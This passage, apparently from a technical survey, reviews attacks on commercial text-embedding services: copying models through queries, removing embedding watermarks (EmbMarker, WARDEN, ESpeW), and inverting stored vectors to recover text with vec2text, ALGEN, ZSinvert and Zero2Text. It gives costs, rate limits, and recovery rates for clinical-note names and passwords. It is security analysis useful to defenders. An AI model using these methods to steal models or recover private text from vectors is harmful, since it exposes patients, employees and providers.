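A provider could spoil the copier's training data by changing the vectors slightly before returning them. Researchers have mostly studied three methods, all on image models: setting every number except the largest few to zero, rounding the numbers, and adding random noise. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which such changes cut a copy's accuracy from 78% to 42%, but Liu and colleagues concluded that the defences they tried weren't enough to stop copying. Sha and colleagues found that keeping only the largest numbers hindered their copies most, but also made the service much less useful.

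Ren and colleagues then showed how a copier can undo much of the damage the defences cause. They trained 128 image models of their own and applied each defence to them, which gave them clean and altered vectors for the same pictures. They used these vectors to train one set of networks to recognise which defence a provider uses, and another to turn altered vectors back into clean ones. The first set nearly always identified the defence correctly, partly because the defences leave obvious traces, such as a row of zeros or a fixed number of decimal places.

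On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the repair raised the accuracy of one type of copy as follows:

| Defence | Without repair | With repair | With repair, defence not seen in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest numbers only | 63.6% | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Rounding | 64.6% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| Noise | 62.3% | 78.6% | 71.2% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment where the copier had prepared for the other two defences. Repair still helped, but less. The main training took four to nine hours on two gaming graphics cards, and the copier can reuse the result against other providers.

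Ren and colleagues tested small image models and measured classification rather than search, so the method might work less well on text. But a provider has little room to make larger changes to text vectors, because the changes would also affect honest customers, who pay for small differences in search quality.

The alternative is to alter only the copier's vectors, which requires identifying the copier. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that acts during the attack and aims to leave legitimate users' vectors intact. It relies on a copier's queries covering much more of the embedding space than those of a customer with a single task. A customer who sorts support tickets, for example, sends fairly similar texts.

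This seems less promising for text search. A company indexing a broad collection of web pages covers much of the embedding space, and its requests would look much like Tamber and colleagues'. Ren and colleagues also object that abnormal queries are hard to define. A copier could spread the queries over several accounts, or start from vectors the provider has published.

Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) reviewed five kinds of defence, including one that makes suspicious users' computers solve a puzzle before they get an answer. They judged all five inadequate for embedding models or hard to adapt to them. Some depend on the labels that classifiers return, and embedding models don't return any.

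### Watermarks

Providers may still be able to prove afterwards that someone copied their model. Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, proposed a watermark called EmbMarker for this purpose. The provider picks 20 moderately common words as triggers and one secret vector w. Whenever a customer's text contains trigger words, the provider mixes some of w into the vector it returns:

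$$e'=\frac{(1-q)\,e+q\,w}{|(1-q)\,e+q\,w|}$$

Here e is the true vector and q is the number of different trigger words in the text divided by four, up to a maximum of 1. In the toy model from earlier, "The invoice is overdue" has the vector (2, 1, 2). If w is (2, −2, −1) and "invoice" is the only trigger word in the text, q is 1/4 and the mixture points in the direction (2, 0.25, 1.25). Its cosine with the true vector is 0.95, so search should still work reasonably well, but its cosine with w is 0.32, up from 0 for the true vector.

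A copy trained on watermarked vectors also places texts containing trigger words closer to the watermark vector w. To check a suspicious service, the provider sends it some texts made up of trigger words and others without any. If the first group's vectors are clearly closer to w, the service was probably trained on the provider's outputs. Peng and colleagues added the watermark to vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and trained copies on them. In all four data sets, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The watermark barely affected the accuracy of classifiers that used the vectors.

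Shetty, Teng and colleagues showed in *WARDEN* (2024) how to remove this watermark. The copier embeds the same texts with an ordinary open model and looks for pairs whose similarity differs unusually between the two models, since these probably contain the watermark. The copier then finds the directions that their vectors share and subtracts them from all the vectors before training. Afterward, the provider's test could no longer identify the copies, while accuracy fell by less than three points on three data sets and rose slightly on the fourth.

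Shetty and colleagues responded with WARDEN, which uses several secret vectors because the copier is less likely to find them all. In *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS* (embeddings as a service), Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) defeated WARDEN too by subtracting more directions. Their own watermark, ESpeW, replaces only the numbers closest to zero in each vector with the corresponding numbers from w. The positions of these numbers differ between vectors, so the marked vectors don't share a common direction. The table shows Wang, Wu and colleagues' results on film reviews when the copier subtracts 50 directions. Accuracy is for a classifier that uses the cleaned vectors to judge whether a review is positive.

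| Watermark | Detected before removal? | Detected after removal? | Accuracy after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No | 86.4% |
| EmbMarker | Yes | No | 90.5% |
| WARDEN | Yes | No | 89.9% |
| ESpeW | Yes | Yes | 86.7% |

Accuracy was about 93% before any attempt to remove a watermark. A copier who doesn't know whether there is a watermark may therefore lose several points by trying to remove one that isn't there.

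Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, class ESpeW with EmbMarker and WARDEN as vulnerable to paraphrasing, since a reworded text may not contain the trigger words. Fei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile*, also exploit the watermarks' dependence on particular words rather than on the text's meaning. A copier can also shorten the vectors before training, say from 1,536 numbers to 1,024. According to *From Essence to Defense* (2025), this makes it hard for the provider to compare the suspect's vectors with w. The provider can avoid this problem by asking the suspect service to embed the text that w came from, so that all the vectors in the comparison come from the same model.

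Chen and colleagues' own method marks texts whose vectors fall in certain neighbourhoods, whatever words they contain. In their tests, it still worked after paraphrasing, shortening and the subtraction attack. They count a result as proof if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues suggest 0.5%. A provider that relied on the 5% threshold alone could accuse about one innocent service in 20. Shetty and colleagues also warn that the more secret vectors a provider checks, the more likely it is that one will match by accident.

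Even a perfect watermark wouldn't prevent copying. Pang, Qi and colleagues (2024) make this point in *ModelShield* about all defences that act after copying has happened, and see their value in asserting rights over the model. The provider also has to be able to query the suspect model, which is easy if a competitor sells access to it but impossible if someone runs it privately. A match shows where the training data came from, but not who collected it. A customer may have collected the vectors and then published them.

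### Using a copy to read stored vectors

Someone who wants to read stolen vectors has no reason to sell access to the copy, so watermarks are little threat to them. Once they have trained the copy, they have full access to it, including its gradients, and the provider can't limit or log their queries to it or cut off their access. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists inversion among the attacks that a copied model makes possible outside the original's access controls.

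A copy's search scores don't establish how well it would do this job. Its vectors are only approximately right, so the true text would probably score below 1, and a close paraphrase might score higher. The attacker could get around this by using the copy for the long search and then sending the best few guesses to the real interface. A score of exactly 1 would confirm the text, and the provider's log would show only a handful of ordinary requests.

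## Recovering text with unlimited queries: vec2text on open and commercial models

Anyone who trains a copy of a closed model to attack the copy with gradients assumes that gradients make stolen vectors easier to read. Full access is at least as useful to an attacker as query-only access, because someone who holds the parameters can also run the model on any text. Measuring how much more useful it is requires running both kinds of attack on vectors from the same models, which *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) did with four models.

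### What gradients add

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover the words in each of 100,000 sentences from a collection of books, but not the word order. Of the four models, they trained two themselves: an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, and a small Transformer, the type that most current language models use. The other two were BERT and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT.

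Gradients are awkward to use on text, because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount, only swap it for another. The full-access attack therefore puts a blend of the whole vocabulary at every position in the sentence and adjusts the blends:

$$\min_{z_1,\dots,z_\ell}\ \big|f(\hat v_1,\dots,\hat v_\ell)-e\big|^2,\qquad \hat v_i=V^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)$$

Here f is the embedding model, e is the stolen vector and ℓ is the number of words. V holds the model's internal vector for every word in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the adjustable scores in z into shares that add up to 1, and a low T pushes the largest share close to 1. When the search ends, the attacker takes the word with the largest share at each position.

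This worked moderately well on the LSTM (F1 of 56.7) and less well on the Transformer (35.6), but failed on BERT (0.9) and ALBERT (3.1). Song and Raghunathan suspect that the upper layers of a deep network represent a sentence more abstractly, so the search returns synonyms or related words.

Their second full-access attack avoids the upper layers. The attacker runs the model on texts of their own, records both the final vector and the plain average of the word vectors that went in at the bottom, and fits a linear map M from the first to the second. They apply M to the stolen vector to estimate the average of the hidden sentence's word vectors, then look for a few words that add up to it:

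$$\min_{z\ge 0}\ \big|V^{\top}z-Me\big|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

Each z is now the weight of one vocabulary word, and the λ term penalises solutions that use many words. The attacker needs the model's parameters for this because they include V.

The query-only attack uses no gradients from the target model. The attacker sends the model 200,000 sentences, collects the vectors, and trains a small network to predict a sentence's words from its vector. The better of two versions predicts the words one at a time, taking into account those already predicted. The table gives the best F1 for each kind of access when the attacker's sentences came from the same book collection as the target sentences.

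| Model | Full access | Queries only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Transformer | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| BERT | 49.7 | 59.8 |
| ALBERT | 62.3 | 74.3 |

The query-only attack did better on three of the four models. An attacker with full access could have used either method, so access to the parameters improved the best result by eight points on the Transformer and not at all on the other three. When the attacker knew less about the targets and prepared with 800,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the query-only attack scored two to five points lower, but the order of the two methods stayed the same.

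The simpler query-only version, which decides on each word separately, found fewer words but made fewer mistakes. On ALBERT, 96% of the words it reported were in the sentence, but it found only 49% of the sentence's words. Someone looking for a particular name in stolen vectors might prefer this version.

Queries also helped identify who wrote a text from its vector. Song and Raghunathan trained a classifier to recognise an author's sentences from their vectors, using 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. With vectors from models they had trained themselves, the classifier was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods that analyse writing style directly. A thief who has the vectors of an anonymous complaint and suspects a particular employee could try this method with a few of that employee's emails.

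The comparison is weak because the two attacks work in completely different ways, so a better gradient method might have reversed the result. There is some evidence that better ones exist. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tried the blending method on Llama 2, an open language model with 32 layers, and it recovered no words from the output of the second layer. Their own gradient attack recovered 53% of the same short prompts exactly.

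Dong and colleagues also come closest to repeating the comparison on modern models, but their attacker has the internal states of a language model. Those states contain a vector for every token, while an embedding compresses the whole text into one vector. On inputs of about 1,000 tokens, their query-only attack reached an F1 of 81.6, which they call comparable to their full-access attack.

Other later work has tested either full access or query-only access. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) used gradients to invert the text embeddings of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space. It compared versions of CLIP but did not compare its attack with a query-only one. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) cites nearly 100% recovery for full-access attacks and 92% for the best query-only attack. The first figure comes from 2021 work by Kugler and colleagues, whose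 attacker again had one vector per token, so the two figures can't be compared. Song and Raghunathan's six-year-old study appears to be the only published test of both kinds of access on the same single-vector text embeddings.

### How vec2text works

The 92% comes from vec2text, an attack that Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023 to recover the whole text in the right order. It requires only the stolen vector and query access to the embedding model.

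The attacker first sends the target model millions of ordinary texts, then uses the resulting text-vector pairs to train a network that generates text from a vector. The network starts from T5-base, an open Google model built to turn one text into another, and has about 235 million parameters. It produces the first guess, which usually has the right subject but many wrong details.

The attacker then sends the guess to the interface and gets its vector. If the guess is right, this vector equals the stolen one. If not, the difference between the two contains information about the error. In the toy model, suppose the stolen vector is (2, 1, 2) and the first guess is "Payment is late", whose vector is (1, 2, 2). The difference is (1, −1, 0). A person would struggle to interpret this, but a network trained on millions of such differences, each paired with the correct text, can learn how to reword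 the guess.

A second network, the corrector, does this job. At round t it receives four things and writes a new guess:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{corrector}\big(e,\ f(x^{(t)}),\ e-f(x^{(t)}),\ x^{(t)}\big)$$

The corrector's inputs are the stolen vector, the vector of the current guess, the difference between them, and the words of the current guess. T5 expects a series of token vectors as input, so a small extra network converts each of the first three inputs into 16 artificial token vectors. The attacker runs the first network on the training texts, embeds its guesses, and trains the corrector to write the original text. Training covers only one correction, but the attacker can apply the corrector repeatedly.

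Morris and colleagues show how this went for a sentence from Wikipedia about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954:

| Round | Birth date | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine with the stolen vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
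| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

Round 3 already had every fact right. The only thing left for round 4 to fix was a missing comma after "August".

A single chain of corrections can get stuck, so the full attack follows several at once, a technique called beam search. With a beam width of 8, the attacker keeps the eight best guesses, has the corrector write eight new versions of each, embeds all 64, and keeps the eight with the highest cosine similarity to the target vector.

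Over 50 rounds, that comes to as many as 3,200 queries per stolen vector. For 32-token texts, this is about 100,000 tokens, which cost roughly one cent at OpenAI's 2023 price. Recovering the text behind a few hundred vectors of interest would therefore cost a few dollars in query fees, and a million vectors would cost around $10,000.

The first guess has little effect on how many texts the corrector recovers. When Morris and colleagues replaced that guess with a random string of tokens, the corrector still recovered 50.0% of texts exactly after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when it started from a trained model's guess.

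### Results on GTR-base and ada-002

Morris and colleagues attacked GTR-base, an open model from Google that returns 768 numbers per text, and text-embedding-ada-002, which was OpenAI's current embedding model at the time. They attacked both through queries and did not use GTR-base's public parameters. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly.

| | GTR-base, 32 tokens | ada-002, about 32 tokens | ada-002, about 81 tokens |
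| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First guess only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 correction | 0.0 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 50 corrections | 40.6 | 14.8 | 3.4 |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 92.0 | 60.9 | 8.0 |

OpenAI's secrecy can't explain the gap between the first two columns, because the attacker used only queries in both cases. The texts came from different sources, Wikipedia for GTR-base and MS MARCO for ada-002. MS MARCO is the set of web passages that Tamber and colleagues used for their copies. The two embedding models also differ in design and vector length, and Morris and colleagues trained a separate pair of networks for each setting.

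Queries alone recover 92 texts in 100 from GTR-base embeddings, so gradients could add at most eight more. There is far more room for improvement at 81 tokens, where queries recovered only 8% of texts exactly from ada-002. It is an open question whether gradients would close that gap. The ada-002 reconstructions still had a token F1 of 84 and a BLEU of 55, so most words were right and many phrases were intact.

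Earlier attacks did much worse on GTR-base. Morris and colleagues ran Song and Raghunathan's query-only method on it and got a token F1 of 51 but a BLEU of 0.3, as one would expect from a method that ignores word order. A 2023 attack that trains the language model GPT-2 to write out the text got a token F1 of 47 and a BLEU of 1.0. Neither attack recovered any text exactly.

Preparing the attack is also cheap. Morris and colleagues estimate that embedding 5 million texts of 70 tokens each cost $35 at 2023 prices. At the price of text-embedding-3-small, it would cost $7. Training the corrector also requires embedding the first guesses, which roughly doubles the cost. Their slowest training run took about two days on four GPUs. The trained attack works on only one embedding model, but it can be used on every vector that model has produced, whichever customer stored it.

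An attacker may not need to train anything to recover text from ada-002 vectors. Seputis and Langerak (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* that Morris and colleagues published the trained networks for ada-002 texts of up to 128 tokens. OpenAI still sells ada-002, and many older databases probably contain its vectors.

### Does it hold up?

Seputis and Langerak reran the published networks on 1,000 texts per setting. They recovered 94.0% of texts exactly on GTR-base, slightly more than originally reported, and 8.1% on ada-002 at 81 tokens, almost the same as the original result.

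Seputis and Langerak couldn't check the 60.9% result because Morris and colleagues haven't released the version they used, which was trained on 32-token texts. The released version recovered only 4.8% of similar 32-token texts. Seputis and Langerak conclude that vec2text is sensitive to text length and works best near the length it was trained on, but they have no clear explanation for such a large drop.

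Length alone can't explain this, because the same network did very well on even shorter texts. The researchers also tested the networks on texts outside their training data, taken from BEIR, the collection of search tests that Tamber and colleagues used. The table shows BLEU scores for ada-002, ordered from shortest texts to longest.

| Texts | Average tokens | Original BLEU | BLEU in the rerun |
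| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal1M news | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO web passages | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| TREC-News articles | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The result at 32 tokens may be poor because those passages are cut off at the 32nd token, often mid-sentence. A network trained mostly on complete passages may continue them past the cutoff. Quora questions are short but complete. If this explanation is right, the 4.8% is weak evidence of how well the released network would do on real short documents, which usually have an ending.

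Several of the rerun's scores on unfamiliar texts are much lower than the originals. Seputis and Langerak attribute this to differences in network versions and sample size, since Morris and colleagues had used as few as 90 texts for some collections. In both sets of results, however, the attack recovers short questions almost perfectly and 128-token news passages poorly.

Companies often split documents into pieces of several hundred tokens before embedding them, but Morris and colleagues didn't test anything longer than 128 tokens. A database of short texts, such as support tickets, search queries or chat messages, is much more exposed to vec2text than a database of contract pages.

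Seputis and Langerak also tested passwords, which are harder to guess from context than ordinary prose. They embedded passwords from a 2015 leak at the web host 000Webhost and ran the published networks on the vectors, with no extra training. The ada-002 network recovered 36% of the easy passwords exactly, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The GTR-base network recovered none, perhaps because it had trained on less data. Each password was embedded on its own, and one inside a long email would presumably be much harder to recover. Still, recovering strings like "tribon1399" shows that a vector can contain a lot more than the gist of a text.

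### Names in clinical notes

Morris and colleagues tested the attack on medical records to see how it would handle private text. They used notes from MIMIC-III, a widely used database of hospital records, in a version where other researchers had inserted fake names where the real ones had been removed for privacy. They cut each note to 32 tokens, kept the notes that contained a name, and embedded them with GTR-base.

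Vec2text recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names, but it recovered only 26% of the notes exactly. Its first guess recovered 11% of full names, so most of the full-name recovery came from the corrections.

The attack was best at recovering common clinical words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst at specific terms such as "hypoxic". In one note it changed the surname Arntson to Arpson and garbled an abbreviation, but it still recovered the fact that a baby was on a ventilator through a tube in its mouth. This would expose the patient almost as much as an exact match.

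These results come from very short notes embedded with an open model, and Morris and colleagues didn't repeat the test on ada-002. The results therefore don't show how many names an attacker would find in a hospital's database of full-length notes embedded with a commercial model. They do show that an attacker doesn't need training texts of the same kind as the stolen ones, since the network for GTR-base was trained on Wikipedia.

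### Newer commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes tested whether newer commercial models are safer than ada-002 by running vec2text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Mistral's mistral-embed, and GTR-base. They changed the code only to call the new interfaces and handle vectors of different lengths. They trained new networks for each model on the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages.

The test used 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long. The instructions are requests people might type to a chatbot.

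| Exact match (%) | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

By exact match, both commercial models leaked more than the open one on every kind of text, and OpenAI's leaked the most. Keeping a model closed did not make its vectors harder to invert by that measure. The order is less clear on some other measures. For paraphrased instructions, the open model, GTR-base, had a BLEU of 24.4, while mistral-embed had 13.8.

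The percentages are far below the 92% that Morris and colleagues got on GTR-base, mostly because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and no beam search, while Morris and colleagues used 50 corrections and a beam of eight. An attacker who cared about a particular vector would search harder, so these figures are closer to a minimum than to a realistic estimate of what can leak. The order of the open and commercial models is also reversed, which illustrates how such rankings depend on the training data and settings of the attack.

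Some of the smaller gaps in the ranking could also be luck, because Elaasar and Lopes trained each network once, from one random seed. The training may also have been unequal. For the same two passes over the data, their first network made 136,772 updates for OpenAI's model and 34,194 for GTR-base, which suggests that they used smaller batches for OpenAI's model. The extra updates may have given that network an advantage.

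Elaasar and Lopes also didn't run the attack with shuffled or blank vectors to measure how much of its success comes from good guessing. T5 has been trained on so much text that it would still produce plausible sentences. This probably matters little for the exact matches, since a particular 70-character sentence could rarely be guessed without information about it. It matters more for their similarity score, BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts by meaning. All the prose reconstructions averaged above 87 out of 100, but two unrelated instructions might also score fairly high.

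Guessing probably contributes to the health results. Many health questions start with the same words, such as "What are the symptoms of", so the network needs to get only the rest from the vector. In the paraphrase test, exact recovery fell for all three models when a language model reworded the general instructions while keeping their meaning, which suggests that familiar phrasing is easier to recover. The health texts are chatbot requests that contain words like "patient" or "vaccine", not clinical notes, so 47.4% shouldn't be taken as the recovery rate for medical records.

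An inaccurate reconstruction can mislead its reader. In an example that Elaasar and Lopes give for OpenAI's model, the original text asks about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults, while the reconstruction asks about its symptoms and how to treat it. A reader would identify the disease correctly but might conclude that someone already had it.

### How much the interface slowed the attack

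Elaasar and Lopes ran GTR-base on their own machine and the other two models over the internet, so their timings give a rough idea of how much the interface slows an attacker.

| | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the first network | 4 hours | 13 hours | 15 hours |
| Training the corrector | 28 hours | 48 hours | 46 hours |
| Attacking 800 texts | 25 minutes | 55 minutes | 60 minutes |

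Attacking a commercial model took about twice as long at both stages. The batch sizes seem to have differed as well as the interface, and Elaasar and Lopes say their training times don't isolate the interface's effect. Even if the interface caused the whole delay, it added about 30 hours to a job the attacker has to do only once.

Mistral's service also refused requests now and then. The researchers' program then waited 4 seconds and tried again, doubling the wait each time up to 2 minutes, for as many as 50 attempts. Ten failures in a row could stall training for more than 10 minutes. Bursts of failures happened several times in each multi-day run, usually at busy times of day, and added between tens of minutes and a few hours, but no limit stopped the researchers from finishing.

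Elaasar and Lopes don't report their query fees. Tamber and colleagues paid $88 to embed nearly the same passages with OpenAI's larger model, so the smaller one would cost about $14, or perhaps twice that with the first guesses included. The computing cost more. Five GPUs running for 61 hours would cost about $230 at the hourly rate Tamber and colleagues paid, and probably somewhat more for the larger GPUs Elaasar and Lopes used.

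For a large database, the time per vector is a bigger obstacle than the training. At 55 minutes for 800 texts, recovering text from a million text-embedding-3-small vectors would take one GPU about 48 days, even with only five corrections each, compared with 22 days for GTR-base. An attacker could rent more GPUs, although the provider's rate limits would eventually cap the speed. They could also use the first network alone to get rough guesses and correct only the promising ones.

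The correction stage also requires the attacker to send a commercial provider many slightly different versions of the same text, and the last of them may be the victim's own words. A provider that looked for this pattern could perhaps spot it. Someone who has downloaded GTR-base can run this stage offline, which seems a more solid advantage of full access than access to gradients.

Morris and colleagues measured how much the attack depends on querying the embedding model for the vector of each guess. They trained a second corrector that could revise its guess repeatedly but was never given its vector. After 50 rounds without beam search, the normal corrector had recovered 52.0% of the texts exactly and the second one 4.2%. They suggest that an attacker could train an imitation of the embedding model and query that instead, as Tamber and colleagues' copies would allow. The attack also needs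 millions of training pairs and fails with only 1,000. A provider that could limit every customer to a small number of queries would therefore defeat vec2text, at least in its original form.

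## Recovering text with few queries: ALGEN, ZSinvert and Zero2Text

A query limit strict enough to stop vec2text may not stop three later attacks, ALGEN, ZSinvert and Zero2Text, which need much less preparation. They recover far less of the text than vec2text does, usually the topic and some of the names. Whether a limit protects stored vectors depends on how harmful that partial recovery is and how low providers are willing to set the limit.

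### What the providers allow

OpenAI raises customers' limits as they buy more credit. The table combines the limits OpenAI lists for text-embedding-3-large with the spending rules in its *Rate limits* guide.

| Tier | Credit bought so far | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Spending cap per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | None | 100, and 2,000 a day | 40,000 | $100 |
| Build | $5 | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
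| Launch | $100 | 10,000 | 5 million | $5,000 |
| Grow | $500 | 10,000 | 10 million | $200,000 |

The smaller model has the same limits at the top tier and costs $0.02 per million tokens instead of $0.13, according to OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-small* page. One request can contain many texts, up to a total of 300,000 tokens, according to an error message a customer posted in the forum thread *Max Total Embeddings Tokens per Request*. The limit on requests therefore rarely matters to someone sending short texts.

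Cohere limits embedding by the number of texts rather than tokens. According to its *Different Types of API Keys and Rate Limits*, both free and paid keys allow 2,000 inputs a minute, though free keys stop at 1,000 calls a month. Customers can ask for higher limits.

OpenAI says its limits are meant to stop people from overloading the service, share capacity fairly and manage server load. It doesn't mention model copying or inversion, and the limits would be poorly suited to preventing either because they restrict how fast a customer can send text but have little effect on the total. Even the $500 a month allowed on the Build tier pays for 25 billion tokens of text-embedding-3-small.

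### ALGEN: a linear map from a few pairs

*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) splits inversion into two tasks, turning vectors into text and translating the victim model's vectors into those of a model the attacker controls. Only the translation requires anything from the victim model.

The attacker embeds 150,000 web texts with Flan-T5, an open Google model, then trains its decoder, the half that writes text, to reproduce each text from its vector. This takes three hours on one GPU. The attacker does it once, without contacting the provider, and can reuse the decoder against any embedding model.

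The attacker then needs a few texts with the vectors that the victim's model gives them. They embed the same texts with Flan-T5 and look for the grid of weights W that best turns the victim's vectors into Flan-T5's:

$$W=\arg\min_{W}\sum_i |v_iW-a_i|^2=V^{+}A$$

Here v is the victim model's vector for text i and a is Flan-T5's. V and A contain all these vectors, one per row. V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which lets the attacker find W in one calculation, without training. If several grids fit the pairs equally well, this calculation gives the smallest. To read a stolen vector, the attacker multiplies it by W and passes the result to the decoder.

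Chen and colleagues tested this on 200 texts at a time and scored the results by ROUGE-L.

| What the attacker has | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- |
| Random vectors, as a baseline | 7 |
| 1 pair | About 10 |
| 30 pairs | Above 20 |
| 1,000 pairs, text-embedding-ada-002 | 41.5 |
| 1,000 pairs, text-embedding-3-large | 41.3 |
| Flan-T5's own vectors, so no translation needed | 54.2 |

The formula casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' description of the attack with one pair as partially successful. Suppose the only pair is "Payment is late", with the toy model's vector (1, 2, 2), and the attacker's own model gives that text (0, 3). The stolen vector (2, 1, 2) then becomes (0, 2.67). Any other stolen vector also becomes a multiple of (0, 3), because the attacker has only one example to translate into. The decoder therefore receives at most a measure of how similar the hidden text is to "Payment is late",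 so the three points above the baseline probably come from wording that many web texts share.

The results with 1,000 pairs are evidence of a leak. The decoder scores only 54 on Flan-T5's own vectors, so translation accounts for about 13 points of the loss and the decoder for much more. An attacker with a better decoder might recover considerably more text with the same 1,000 pairs.

Most of what the attack recovers is still approximate. Chen and colleagues compared the names, dates and numbers in the original texts with those in the reconstructions. For OpenAI's model, the overall F1 was 22, with 53 for products, 34 for organisations, 16 for countries and cities, and 14 for dates. An attacker might learn which company a document is about but would often get the date wrong.

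The attack also works across languages to some extent. A decoder trained on English turned the vector of a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon into "a chemical compound composed of carbon". This output gets a very low score on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, but it would still be useful to an attacker who can't read French.

An attacker with query access can create text-embedding pairs instead of waiting for them to leak. Embedding 1,000 short texts takes about 28,000 tokens, which costs less than a tenth of a cent with text-embedding-3-small. Cohere's free key allows 1,000 calls a month, which is enough even with one text per call. No provider could set a limit low enough to prevent an attacker from collecting this many pairs and still have customers.

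Choosing the right texts is harder. Chen and colleagues got a score of 41 when the pairs and the stolen texts came from the same collection of web pages. On ada-002 vectors of MS MARCO passages, a decoder trained on MS MARCO scored 24, and one trained on the first collection scored 19. In a test described below, Kim, Kang and colleagues took both the decoder's training texts and the pairs from a different collection than the stolen texts, and ALGEN scored about 14 on OpenAI's models. An attacker who knows that the database contains, say, insurance claims can write or find similar ones, but one who doesn't know will do much worse.

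### ZSinvert: guessing word by word

Zhang and colleagues' attack, ZSinvert, runs a separate search for each stolen vector, which avoids the problem of choosing texts. It uses an ordinary language model to propose words and the victim's embedding model to score them.

The attacker prompts the language model with "tell me a story", collects its 30 most likely first words, embeds each one with the victim's model, and compares the results with the stolen vector. The attacker then extends each of the 30 openings with 30 possible continuations, embeds the resulting 900 partial texts, and keeps the 30 with the highest cosine similarity to the stolen vector. The attacker repeats these steps until the text is long enough.

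The result usually has the right subject, so the attacker runs the search again, this time prompting for a sentence similar to the first result. A separate correction model then takes the results so far and generates a best guess at the original text. Zhang and colleagues trained this model in ten minutes on reconstructions of just 400 passages, using vectors from Contriever, an open embedding model. It also improved reconstructions from the three other embedding models they tested, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain it for each victim.

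The correction model never sees the stolen vector. On one embedding model, GTE-Qwen, it raised the token F1 from 23 to 50 but lowered the cosine similarity from 90 to 81 on a scale of 0 to 100. It had apparently learned what kinds of mistakes the search makes, so it could restore the likely wording, but the corrected text matched the vector less closely.

Zhang and colleagues tested ZSinvert on the first 32 tokens of web passages from MS MARCO and of emails from employees of Enron, the collapsed US energy company. For the emails, they left out the correction model because they cared more about recovering the meaning than the exact words.

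| Embedding model | F1 on web passages | F1 on emails | Emails judged to leak information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 59.5 | 63.9 | 86% |
| GTR | 54.4 | 30.0 | 88% |
| GTE | 52.9 | 34.8 | 82% |
| GTE-Qwen | 50.4 | 21.6 | 92% |

The leakage figures are GPT-4's yes-or-no judgements, and they don't track the F1 scores. GPT-4 judged the most emails to leak for the model with the fewest recovered words. A yes may mean only that the recovered text conveyed the email's topic.

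Some reconstructions revealed more. The reconstruction of an email congratulating a colleague on promotion to MD was ungrammatical, but it still offered congratulations and mentioned both the promotion and the title. Another reconstruction reworded a web passage about paying around $450 to remove a 45-foot tree, with both numbers correct.

ZSinvert recovers text much less accurately than vec2text. Its F1 on GTR was 54, whereas vec2text recovered 92% of short texts exactly from GTR-base. But ZSinvert handles longer texts better than one might expect. On Contriever, its F1 stayed between 48 and 53 as passages grew from 16 to 128 tokens.

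All four embedding models are open, and Zhang and colleagues ran them on their own GPU, where queries are free. They say ZSinvert needs many fewer queries than vec2text because it doesn't use 5 million training pairs. But ZSinvert tries 900 partial texts per word, so one pass over a 32-token text takes about 28,000 queries, and the three rounds used on each email would take roughly 100,000. After about 50 emails, an attacker using ZSinvert would have sent as many texts as the whole vec2text training set contains.

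Through a commercial interface, this would cost 3 or 4 cents per email at the price of text-embedding-3-small. That is cheap for one important email, but a million emails would cost about $30,000. A limit on queries would hinder ZSinvert more than the other attacks.

### Zero2Text: making most guesses offline

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) combines the word-by-word search with ALGEN's linear map. The attacker embeds every guess with a small open model on their own machine and uses the map to predict what the victim's model would return. They send only the most promising guesses to the provider and use the returned embeddings to improve the map.

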